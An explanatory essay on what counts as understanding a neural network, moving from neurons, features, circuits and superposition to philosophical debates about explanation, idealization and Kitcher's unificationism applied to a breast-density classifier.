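# What counts as understanding a neural network's behaviour

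## What is there to explain about a network whose every weight is known?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the general layout of the steps, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers that govern them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Their makers can look up every number inside them but usually cannot say how a model arrives at what it writes. Researchers in the field try to explain this, but they disagree about what would count as an explanation.

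### Neurons, weights and language models

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which holds a single number called its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each one receives the activations of the layer before it through connections whose strengths are called weights. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) gives the rule for combining them: the neuron multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds up the products, then adds a number of its own, called the bias. It usually then applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

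Take a made-up neuron with three incoming connections, whose weights are 1.5, 1 and −2, and with a bias of −3. If the incoming activations are 2, 1 and 0, the sum is

(1.5 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (−2 × 0) − 3 = 1

and the neuron's activation is 1. If the third incoming activation rises from 0 to 1, the sum falls to −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. Most of the work inside a network is arithmetic of this sort, repeated millions or billions of times.

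A network's parameters are its weights and biases. Nobody knows in advance which values will work well, so training starts from random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

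Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that makes it easier to analyse. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its results to that list, and the running total is called the residual stream. These results come from two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect a noun several words earlier. MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons, work on each token's list separately. The last step converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has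 96 layers.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The arithmetic of the made-up neuron doesn't show what the neuron is for. Suppose that its first input is high when there are wheels at the bottom of a patch of an image, its second when there are windows at the top, and its third when there is dog fur. Wheels alone give 3 − 3 = 0. Windows alone give 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0. The activation rises above zero only when wheels and windows appear together, and dog fur lowers it, so the neuron is a crude car detector. The weights are the same as before, but they now make sense because we know what the inputs mean.

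In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a real neuron much like this one in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. It responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. The essay also set the vocabulary the field still uses. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often the feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. In this example, the circuit consists of the wheel and window features, the car feature, and the weights that join them.

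The definition of a feature is not firm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah considered defining a feature as any function of the input but found this too loose, since an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats would qualify as readily as cars do. Restricting features to properties that people can name is too narrow, because a network may represent things people have no word for.

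Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three had in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so it can't be interpreted as simply as the car detector's weights.

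One proposed explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Olah and colleagues introduced the term to describe what happens in the layer after the car detector, where the car feature is spread over several neurons that otherwise respond mainly to dogs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea by fitting three colours into two dimensions. Red, green and blue can be drawn as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto the red arrow measures how much red is present. Pure red scores 1. Pure green or pure blue scores −½, which ReLU removes, so a single colour is recovered perfectly. Red and green together score only ½ each, because they interfere. The method therefore works well when features are sparse,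 meaning that few are active at once. Experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), including some on small networks with five features and two dimensions, showed that training does store extra features this way when they are sparse. Researchers still dispute whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of large language models.

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It approximates an activation list *h* as α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction in the dictionary, each α is that feature's strength on the current input, and nearly all the α's are zero. The dictionary can have millions of entries. The autoencoder doesn't label them, so a person or another model has to work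 out what each one responds to.

### The straightforward explanation

In one sense, the full list of a network's weights and operations already explains its behaviour. Suppose a network *f* turns an input *x* into an output *y*. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the trace of that computation the straightforward explanation. It lists every multiplication, addition and cut-off at zero on the way from *x* to *y*. For the made-up neuron, it is the single line of arithmetic above. For a large language model, it would run to billions of lines. Every neural network has a straightforward explanation for every input, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

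Someone who has a network's weights and can run the network has access that scientists in most fields would envy. They can reproduce any output exactly, compute the output for a new input, or change one weight or activation and see exactly what changes, all without measurement error.

Yet nearly everyone feels that knowing the weights leaves something out. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people who read the code understand it. Training then produces millions of weights. They wrote that even with access to all of these weights, neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They added that the weights alone are of little use beyond the exact task the network already performs,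 whereas someone who knows the training recipe can build variants and adapt them to new problems. They concluded that people currently understand how networks come about far better than they understand the trained networks.

Among other things, the trace omits what its numbers mean. The car detector's trace contains the number 1, but nothing in it indicates that 1 stands for "car". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of a computation: its goal, the algorithm that achieves the goal and the physical means that carry out the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these levels to identify what the straightforward explanation lacks. It fully describes the physical means but doesn't describe the algorithm or the goal.

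The trace also covers only one input at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so nobody can learn what a model does in general by running it on every input. Olah takes some encouragement from ordinary software, which also has too many possible inputs to test. He compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer executes, and its activations to the computer's memory. Engineers can work out what a compiled program does by finding which parts of memory act as variables and what each variable stands for. On this view, the weights already contain a general account of what the network does, but in a form that people cannot yet read.

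Putting a network's weights in a more readable form may not be enough to make the network understandable. Elhage and colleagues studied a toy transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no MLP layers, and rewrote its weights as tables that relate words directly to words. The entries help determine, for example, how much more likely "mind" becomes as the next word when the current word is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. This gave every parameter a plain meaning, but one such table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues called the result "a compressed Chinese room", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. They judged that no mystery about the algorithm remained, but that the tables contained far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

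The rewriting did make at least one kind of mistake easier to recognise. Each head stores its patterns in two separate tables, one for where to look and one for what to predict, so a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. A trace of the model on any one sentence would contain the same arithmetic, but the reader would have no reason to suspect that the mistake was part of a wider pattern.

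### One output, one ability, or the whole model

Philosophers call the target of an explanation the explanandum, and much confusion about neural networks comes from leaving it unstated. Someone may want to know why a model gave one particular output. The straightforward explanation addresses this question, and so does research on what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls query-level circuits. This research traces how features interact on a single prompt to produce the model's decision. The output in these studies is usually one token. A user who asks why a chatbot gave bad advice is asking about a whole answer, hundreds of tokens long, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

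Someone else may want to explain an ability. A much-studied example is indirect object identification, the ability to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers define the ability by a set of prompts that require it, then look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's performance on those prompts. The hardest thing to explain is everything the model does. Elhage and colleagues could attempt this with their one-layer transformer because it was so small.

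An explanation at one of these scales may not apply at another. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary. An accurate explanation of one output could therefore give the wrong idea of how the model performs the task in general, and a circuit that explains the general ability doesn't explain what else its components do on other prompts.

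### Predicting, explaining and understanding

Success in explaining the same thing can also take different forms. One is prediction, which means knowing what a model will do on an input before running it. This doesn't require looking inside the model. A user who has often challenged a certain chatbot may know that it backs down. Much testing of AI systems likewise uses behavioural methods, such as benchmarks, which record which outputs follow which inputs. Input attribution goes slightly further by identifying the words or pixels that most influenced an output, often highlighting them in a picture called a saliency map. Neither method shows how the model gets from input to output. Barez and colleagues note that two models may agree on every test question while one relies on a sound procedure and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere.

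Explaining a network's behaviour means answering a why-question about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model known only by its track record to an oracle. An investor may have grounds to trust the oracle's stock tip without knowing why the stock should rise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the model for this missing kind of explanation. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Many people now apply it to any research on a model's internals, but in its stricter sense it requires evidence about causes. Researchers get that evidence by intervening on the network, for instance through ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of it to see what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's most ambitious aim as a complete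 specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, a readable outline of a program.

Understanding is something a person has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a common view in the philosophy of science that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. An explanation could then exist on paper without anyone understanding the phenomenon, and the straightforward explanation seems to be an example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do count it as an explanation, though typically not a good one. A stricter critic could reply that printing out a text no reader can take in doesn't explain anything, while a more lenient one could say that the printout explains everything and only the limits of human memory keep us from understanding it.

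## Can an explanation be too complex to count as one?

The fullest defence of the unreadable printout comes from work on medical AI. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept that complexity can make an explanation hard to understand, or even bad, but deny that it can stop something from being an explanation. They call this claim the indefeasibility thesis. Hospitals use neural networks to read scans, and many people want these networks to be explainable, so that doctors can justify decisions to patients and catch rules that lead to mistakes. The paper rejects the common view that this demand conflicts with accuracy, on which the most accurate networks are less explainable because they are the most complex.

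Their argument starts from a structure that the main theories of explanation share: a thing to be explained (the explanandum), a set of statements that explain it (the explanans), and some process that connects the two. Whether the result is an explanation depends on the kind of statements and the kind of connection, not on length. Suppose that a law L and an observation E together entail x. If L is replaced with a longer list of laws, L₁ to Lₙ, which jointly entail L, then L₁ to Lₙ and E still entail x.

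Suppose a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could add the distance, the friction and the equations for the force, and the longer account would still be a deduction. Even irrelevant additions make an explanation worse without making it fail. Someone who explains why salt dissolved and adds a remark about enchanted salt has explained it badly. The explanation fails only if the remark replaces the true law, so that the premises state that only enchanted salt dissolves.

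### Four accounts and one classifier

Philosophers disagree about which kind of connection is explanatory, so Erasmus and colleagues test the thesis against four well-known accounts of explanation. Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge breast density from mammograms, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The first 17 layers slide small grids of weights across the image, and the last turns the results into a score for each of four categories, from fatty to dense. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. In testing, it agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time, or 87% when the only choice was dense or not dense. In the clinic, agreement rose to 90% and 94%, respectively.

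Under the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation must be a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law or something like one. To explain why the network called a certain mammogram dense, one can deduce the label from the straightforward explanation, with the weights serving as laws, and the rule that an image goes into its most probable category.

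Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers cases where the premises make the explanandum probable but not certain. For instance, a BRCA1 mutation makes breast cancer more likely, so it helps explain why a patient with the mutation has the disease. In applying this account, Erasmus and colleagues change the explanandum to why the classifier is usually right. They treat the training procedure as the statistical laws and the training images as the particular facts.

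In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining something means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. An explanation has to cite causal processes, such as a sound wave moving through air, and the interactions in which they change one another. In noise cancellation, for example, one sound wave interacts with another of opposite phase. In the classifier, each layer's operations on the image count as the processes and the signals between neurons as the interactions.

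The new mechanist account requires a set of entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, with no gaps between start and finish. An explanation of protein synthesis, for example, names the ribosomes and the RNA and describes what they do. In the classifier, the entities are neurons and layers, the activity is signalling, and the mechanism starts with the mammogram and ends with the category. Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to go below the network to the computer's circuitry unless something about the network's output depends on the hardware. They also allow for higher-level mechanisms, in which particular layers or neurons have roles that people can recognise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these, but if the thesis is right, the network is explainable even before anyone finds them.

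Yunus Prasetya objected that the list leaves out Philip Kitcher's account, on which explaining means deriving many facts from few patterns, so added complexity can seriously weaken an explanation. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) replied in part by distinguishing explanations from good explanations, writing that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations."

### Laws, truth and causes

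In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Páez denies that networks fit any of the four accounts. In his view, the claim that they are explainable is trivial if an explanation is whatever actually produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was, and false if an explanation is a true text that someone can always write down. Erasmus and colleagues mean a text, so the dispute is over whether such a text can meet the accounts' requirements.

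Hempel required laws to be general, and he ruled out anything equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. A description of a trained network looks like such a list, since it states that one weight is 0.3, another is −1.2, and so on. A defender could treat the weights as the particular facts and use arithmetic for the general premises. The deduction would then be valid, but only as the kind of formal proof that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, with no law of nature in it. The dispute is over whether such a proof explains anything.

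Páez also argues that nobody can check whether the premises are true, because the hidden layers are inaccessible and many settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. This is his weakest objection. A hospital that buys a classifier may never see its weights, but the developer can read them from a file. The developer can check which weights training produced even if others would have fit the data equally well.

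His objection to the statistical explanation is stronger. Hempel wanted to explain single events, but from the version that Erasmus and colleagues offer, a patient learns only that the classifier is usually right, which she may have known already, and not how it came to label her own mammogram.

Páez objects to the two causal accounts on the grounds that the signals in a network are numbers, not physical quantities, so talk of causes is only an analogy. The chips that run the network do contain physical causes, but there is no way to match them to the mathematical steps. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, also interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms. The objection has less force against James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if an intervention on X changes Y. A researcher who changes the output by altering one activation has found a cause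 in this sense. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's account aside because it requires explanations to be satisfying, which they think has no bearing on whether something is explainable. As a result, the causal accounts they defend are the ones that suit networks least.

### Explanation without understanding

Even if all these objections fail, the thesis is weaker than it seems. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the classifier is explainable, not that anyone understands it. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they hold that understanding also requires something in the person, which some philosophers describe as a state of mind and others as an ability. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may baffle a radiologist. You can't understand something without being able to explain it, but you can explain it without understanding it. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that students often learn to explain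 a thing before they understand it.

Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as turning an explanation into another that is more understandable. One way is to explain less. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, *h*(*x*) = |*x*|. For someone who cares only about positive inputs, *f*(*x*) = *x* is enough, and they call this a local interpretation. Another way is to replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, can approximate the network as closely as one likes, but the trees that imitate useful networks well tend to be very large. A third way is to restate the explanation in more familiar terms, for example by finding that a variable *v* stands for the white tissue on a mammogram.

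So an interpretation succeeds when a particular person finds the new explanation easier to understand than the old one. Erasmus and colleagues don't say how to measure this, and they admit that applying their framework requires first deciding what makes an explanation understandable. Scorzato (2024) instead ties a model's interpretability to its complexity in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's individual skill.

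Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the division between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if they already had explanations. They also don't seem to start with an explanation that they want to improve. They want to understand the model. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as synonyms and define both through understanding.

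### Derivations that nobody can follow

The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", but it is also substantive. The argument for the thesis shows that a longer deduction is still a deduction. It shows that the longer deduction is still an explanation only if being a deduction is enough to make something an explanation, which philosophers who tie explanation to an audience deny. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta takes their side in the comments on *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, a blog post about theories of the brain, where she excludes any theory that the best-qualified neuroscientists could not comprehend.

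The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof relies on a computer for many of its steps. It establishes that the theorem is true, but knowing that every step is correct does little to explain why four colours are enough. Erasmus and colleagues use the same proof as an example of a deduction too long to hold in mind, where the task is to find a shorter one.

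*Explaining Necessary Truths* (2025) proposes that people find reasons for a deductive truth when they discover simplifying steps as they search. When a problem has no such steps, they think of a mistake they might have made and treat avoiding it as the reason. The evidence is indirect, since the logic puzzles were solved by the language model GPT-4o instead of human subjects.

An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies did so by detecting snow, which happened to appear with the wolves in its training pictures. A full trace of the arithmetic would have included every multiplication that involved a snowy pixel, but a person could have read it for years without noticing that the network relied on snow, or that it would fail on a wolf in a green field. A much simpler model of the network, though strictly speaking false, revealed this reliance.

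### Understanding through a false model

Fleisher (2022) discusses the wolf classifier, among other examples, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He treats understanding as the basic notion. On his account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A model is interpretable to someone if that person can understand it well enough.

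LIME, the method that exposed the snow, explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out parts of a picture or changing the salary on a loan application, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. Critics object that this is a rationalization and can offer only an illusion of understanding, because the weighted sum computes something quite different from what the network computes and sometimes gives different answers.

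Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists rely on models with the same two faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It assumes that the molecules never interact, which is false, yet students who learn it understand something about gases. A more extreme example is a model of why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed. It treats sharing as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats don't meet these conditions, but the model isolates the long-run advantage of returning favours. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealizations.

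Fleisher argues that idealizations help because they make a model simple enough to grasp, mark certain factors as unimportant, and pick out one causal pattern among many. LIME does all three by reducing a huge calculation to a short list, setting the minor features to zero, and considering only small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant could make. For the mammogram, a successful explanation would be a picture with the unimportant areas greyed out, from which a radiologist could tell what led to the label and what would have changed it. The picture need not show anything about the layers in between, so an explanation can meet Fleisher's standard without describing a mechanism. But his defence also applies to mechanistic work, because a circuit is an idealization too if researchers describe a task as though the rest of the network did nothing.

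Some distortions are harmful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but overstated the farms' share of the pollution. The gas law also leaves out interactions, but physicists can add them back term by term and see that they hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan accepts that LIME aims for this harmless kind of idealization but questions whether it succeeds.

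The strictest test Sullivan proposes requires the simple model to match the network on every input. In one comparison, the best method of LIME's type only approached 85% agreement, and LIME itself often did worse. Another test deletes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run this test, but other researchers had made LIME's explanations hide the feature that mattered most. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree with one another and that successes may be rare. His argument removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't show how often the comparison with the gas law holds for a given method.

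### Understanding as something a person can do

Páez goes further than Fleisher and would drop the word "explanation" from the field's name, calling it "understandable AI" instead. He agrees that a false model can be, in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase, "true enough". He prefers small decision trees and lists of rules that imitate the whole network. He judges them by what they allow a person to do, such as correctly work out what the output would have been for a different input, repair the system, or exploit it. To test whether a radiologist understands the breast-density classifier, one would show her new mammograms and ask her to predict how the classifier will rate them.

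By this standard, someone with the weights and a computer would count as understanding the network without having any insight into it, because they could answer any such question by running it again. The philosopher Henk de Regt, on whom Páez draws, holds that a scientist who finds a theory intelligible can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. That condition excludes this case, but under it the straightforward explanation of a large network also fails, however complete it is.

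The experiments that Páez cites had disappointing results for simpler explanations too. In one study, saliency maps barely helped people predict an image classifier's output on new images. In another, participants who were told how a system's advice would have changed under different circumstances did no better than people who received no explanation. Participants who saw rules became better at naming the factor behind a given piece of advice, but not at predicting what the system would advise next.

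## Must an explanation derive many behaviours from a few patterns?

Under any of the four accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues applied to the breast-density classifier, we can judge an explanation by itself. Under Philip Kitcher's account, called unificationism, we must also consider what else the same reasoning can derive, because Kitcher holds that a derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the set of derivations that best organises everything scientists accept. If he is right, a long and accurate derivation can fail to explain its conclusion because its reasoning applies to too little, and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

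Kitcher proposed the account in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and developed it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He started from Michael Friedman's idea that science produces understanding by reducing the number of brute facts, which people have to accept without explanation. Kitcher thought this was nearly right, but that understanding also comes from seeing a shared pattern in situations that looked different. He therefore counted patterns of reasoning instead of facts.

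### What an argument pattern contains

Kitcher calls a sentence schematic when letters replace some of its words. For example, "Organisms with two copies of the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms with two copies of A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace the letters. Here, the name of an allele (a variant of a gene) must replace A, and the name of a trait must replace P. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a classification specifies which of them are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules. An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

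Newtonian mechanics is the standard example of a theory that explains a great deal with few patterns. A simplified pattern for motion might read:

1. The total force on α is β.
2. The mass of α is μ.
3. Force equals mass times acceleration.
4. The acceleration of α is β ÷ μ.

The filling instructions require a body for α, a force for β and a mass for μ. The classification marks the first three lines as premises and the fourth as derived from them by algebra. Near the ground, gravity pulls on a one-kilogram stone with a force of about 9.8 newtons, so a falling stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is, so gravity pulls on each kilogram of the Moon 3,600 times more weakly. The same four lines give the Moon an acceleration of about 0.0027 metres per second squared, just enough to bend its path into an orbit. With extra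 steps that turn accelerations into positions, the pattern also covers cannonballs, planets and tides.

Patterns differ in stringency, or how tightly they restrict what can fill their blanks. Almost any sentences can fill the blanks in "If P then Q; P; therefore Q", so the arguments that fit it may have nothing interesting in common. A pattern with no blanks fits exactly one argument. Newton's pattern lies between these extremes, since it applies to many bodies but always involves forces and masses.

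Kitcher thinks that learning a theory means learning patterns more than laws. Some physics students can recite Newton's laws but can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter, because they haven't learned the patterns. Classical geneticists had almost no laws that held for the transmission of all genes, but they shared a way of working out which traits to expect in a family, which they adjusted from case to case. This weakens one of Páez's complaints about neural networks, that a list of weights contains no law of nature. On Kitcher's account, the list doesn't need one as long as the weights are part of a widely used pattern.

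### How sets of derivations compete

Scientists can derive some accepted statements from others in many ways. Kitcher compares whole sets of these derivations, and he admits only derivations with valid steps and accepted premises. Anyone who adopts a pattern must also adopt every acceptable derivation that fits it. For example, someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars must also accept the explanation it gives for the path of Venus.

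A set ranks higher if it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, or uses more stringent ones. Kitcher calls the highest-ranking set the explanatory store, and its members are the explanations. He doesn't say how many more conclusions a set must reach to make up for one extra pattern, so his comparisons are clear only when one set does at least as well as another on every count. For other cases, he hopes a third set would combine the merits of both, but he admits he doesn't know whether this is true.

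The ranking would be worthless if people could join two unrelated patterns with an "or" and count them as one. Kitcher therefore requires the terms in a pattern to be projectable, meaning that what we observe in some instances gives us reason to expect the same in others. A derivation from "all enchanted salt dissolves" covers only enchanted salt. Someone who uses it must either keep the ordinary chemical explanation as well, and so have one pattern too many, or fail to explain why other salt dissolves. Under Kitcher's rule, they can't avoid this choice by merging the two patterns into one about "salt that is either enchanted or made of sodium chloride".

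### A lookup table and a rule

For example, a device might take two digits and display the larger one. It would display 7 for 3 and 7, 8 for 8 and 2, and 4 for 4 and 4. There are 100 possible inputs, so there are 100 outputs to explain.

We can derive the device's 100 outputs from a lookup table that lists the output for every input. In the crudest version, each entry has its own pattern, which makes 100 patterns: "For 3 and 7 the table has 7, and the device displays what the table has, so it displays 7." But if we replace the digits with letters, one pattern yields all 100 outputs: "For α and β the table has γ, and the device displays what the table has, so it displays γ." The rule also needs one pattern: "The device displays the larger of its inputs, and the larger of α and β is γ, so it displays γ." The table and the rule therefore need the same number of patterns and yield the same range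 of conclusions.

The rule's pattern is more stringent than the table's, because its premise about the device contains the fixed words "the larger of its inputs" where the table's premise has a blank. The table's pattern would work just as well for a device whose outputs someone had picked at random. The difference is clearer if we also count the facts about the device that each explanation takes for granted. The last row supposes that the device has a fault and displays 0 for three of the pairs.

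| Explanation | Patterns | Facts taken for granted | Outputs derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one pattern per entry | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lookup table, one pattern with blanks | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Rule with three exceptions | 2 | 4 | 100 |

Someone could reduce the last row to one pattern again by inventing the word "glarger", which means "larger, except for these three pairs, where it means 0". Kitcher's requirement excludes the word, since seeing the device display the larger digit for some pairs is no reason to expect a 0 for others. The requirement must be applied carefully to neural networks, which may represent features that people have no word for. Kitcher lets scientists add new terms when this unifies their beliefs, as James Clerk Maxwell did by treating light as an electromagnetic wave. But they must first answer any existing arguments against treating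 alike the cases a new term groups together.

The single-pattern lookup table resembles a construction that Gijsbers uses against Kitcher in *Explanation and determination* (2011). For any pattern, one can write a rival that derives each of the same conclusions from itself. The rivals are as few, as stringent and as wide-ranging as the originals, but they explain nothing. In 1981 Kitcher tried to exclude them by rejecting any pattern that could yield every sentence once its filling instructions were relaxed. Gijsbers replies that "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes this test, because however we replace α, the conclusion is still that something is bigger than the moon.

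Gijsbers prefers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert's theory, in which unification depends on how many facts remain underived. By that standard the lookup table unifies nothing, since it assumes 100 facts to derive 100.

### Millions of weights as premises

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya (2022) applies Kitcher's standard to the breast-density classifier, an artificial neural network (ANN). He treats one run of the network as an argument. The input neurons act as blanks that only pixel values may fill, so the pattern is stringent. But every weight becomes a premise, and a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. The range is also narrow, because the network only sorts images of breast tissue, whereas Newton's few laws cover planets, projectiles and tides. Prasetya accepts that any cut-off for "few enough" premises would be arbitrary, but he thinks the classifier clearly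 fails the standard. He concludes that the classifier, and AI systems in general, are not explainable in the unificationist sense.

The complaint about range seems to confuse the question of why a patient's breast tissue is dense with the question of why the network labelled an image dense. The network's weights can't answer the first question, whatever their range, because the tissue would be just as dense if the network had never existed. Inferring the tissue's density from an image no more explains it than inferring a tower's height from its shadow explains the height. Erasmus and colleagues wanted to answer the second question, so their conclusions are statements about the network, one for each image it could receive. Prasetya judges the network as a theory of breast tissue when he calls the range narrow, but he judges an explanation of the network when he counts the weights as premises.

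Kitcher could reply that the statements about the network are all of one kind, but his official measure is the number of conclusions, not their variety. If the images measured 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images would have more than 157,000 digits. A lookup table would need an entry for each image, whereas 11 million weights determine the network's output for all of them. By this measure, the straightforward explanation unifies the network's behaviour to a very high degree.

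Almost all of those images are meaningless static, though, and nobody needs their labels explained. Suppose we want to explain only the labels of the test mammograms, of which there were fewer than 9,000. The network has over a thousand weights for each of these labels, so it would be far quicker to list the labels. Whether the weights unify anything therefore depends on which outputs we want to explain.

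Prasetya's complaint about the number of premises also fits Kitcher's theory less well than it first appears, because Kitcher counts patterns, and the derivations for all of the images share a single pattern. We could replace the weights with blanks, so that one pattern of multiplying, adding and setting negative values to zero covered every network of the same design. We would then supply the weights for each network, just as we supply masses and positions in Newtonian mechanics instead of deriving them from the laws.

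Prasetya warns against disguising many premises as one by joining them with "and", but treating the weights as fillings doesn't require this. His remaining objection is that predicting a planet's motion takes a handful of measured numbers, while predicting the classifier's label takes 11 million. This is closer to Friedman's version of unificationism than to Kitcher's, but it is still reasonable, because the lookup table also used a single pattern.

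### Principles from which the weights would follow

Prasetya allows one exception. His conclusion holds unless there is a smaller set of principles from which someone could derive the weights.

Kitcher describes several cases in which scientists turned premises into conclusions in this way, and calls the process explanation extension. In the early nineteenth century, chemists explained why a compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight. They derived the ratio from the compound's formula and the weights of its atoms, but they had to take the formula for granted. Later chemists derived formulas from rules about how many bonds each element can form. Their successors derived those rules from the arrangement of electrons in atoms and, in the simplest cases, derived that arrangement from quantum mechanics. The original argument remained valid as the last step of a longer one.

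The explanation of a network can be extended to include its training. The final weights can be derived from the training program, the starting values, the data and a record of any random choices, and the same pattern of reasoning applies to every network trained by that method. This derivation resembles what Kitcher calls an origin-and-development explanation, which derives the size of a tower from its designer's plans and from what has happened to it since. In one respect it is better than its counterpart in biology, because a computer can go through every step of training, while biologists can rarely derive a trait from a DNA sequence because they know too little about the cells and embryos in between.

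But the training data make this a larger set of premises. Even at 256 by 256 pixels, the 41,479 training mammograms would contain about 2.7 billion numbers, or roughly 250 for every weight. Someone who counts patterns and treats the mammograms as fillings can still call the derivation an advance, but someone who counts brute facts can't. Either way, the derivation explains why the weights have their values but doesn't describe what the trained network does with an image.

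We could also derive the weights from what the parts of the network represent. The weights from the wheel and window neurons to InceptionV1's car detector make sense once we know that cars have wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. From that fact we can work out which connections should be positive and where, but not their exact values.

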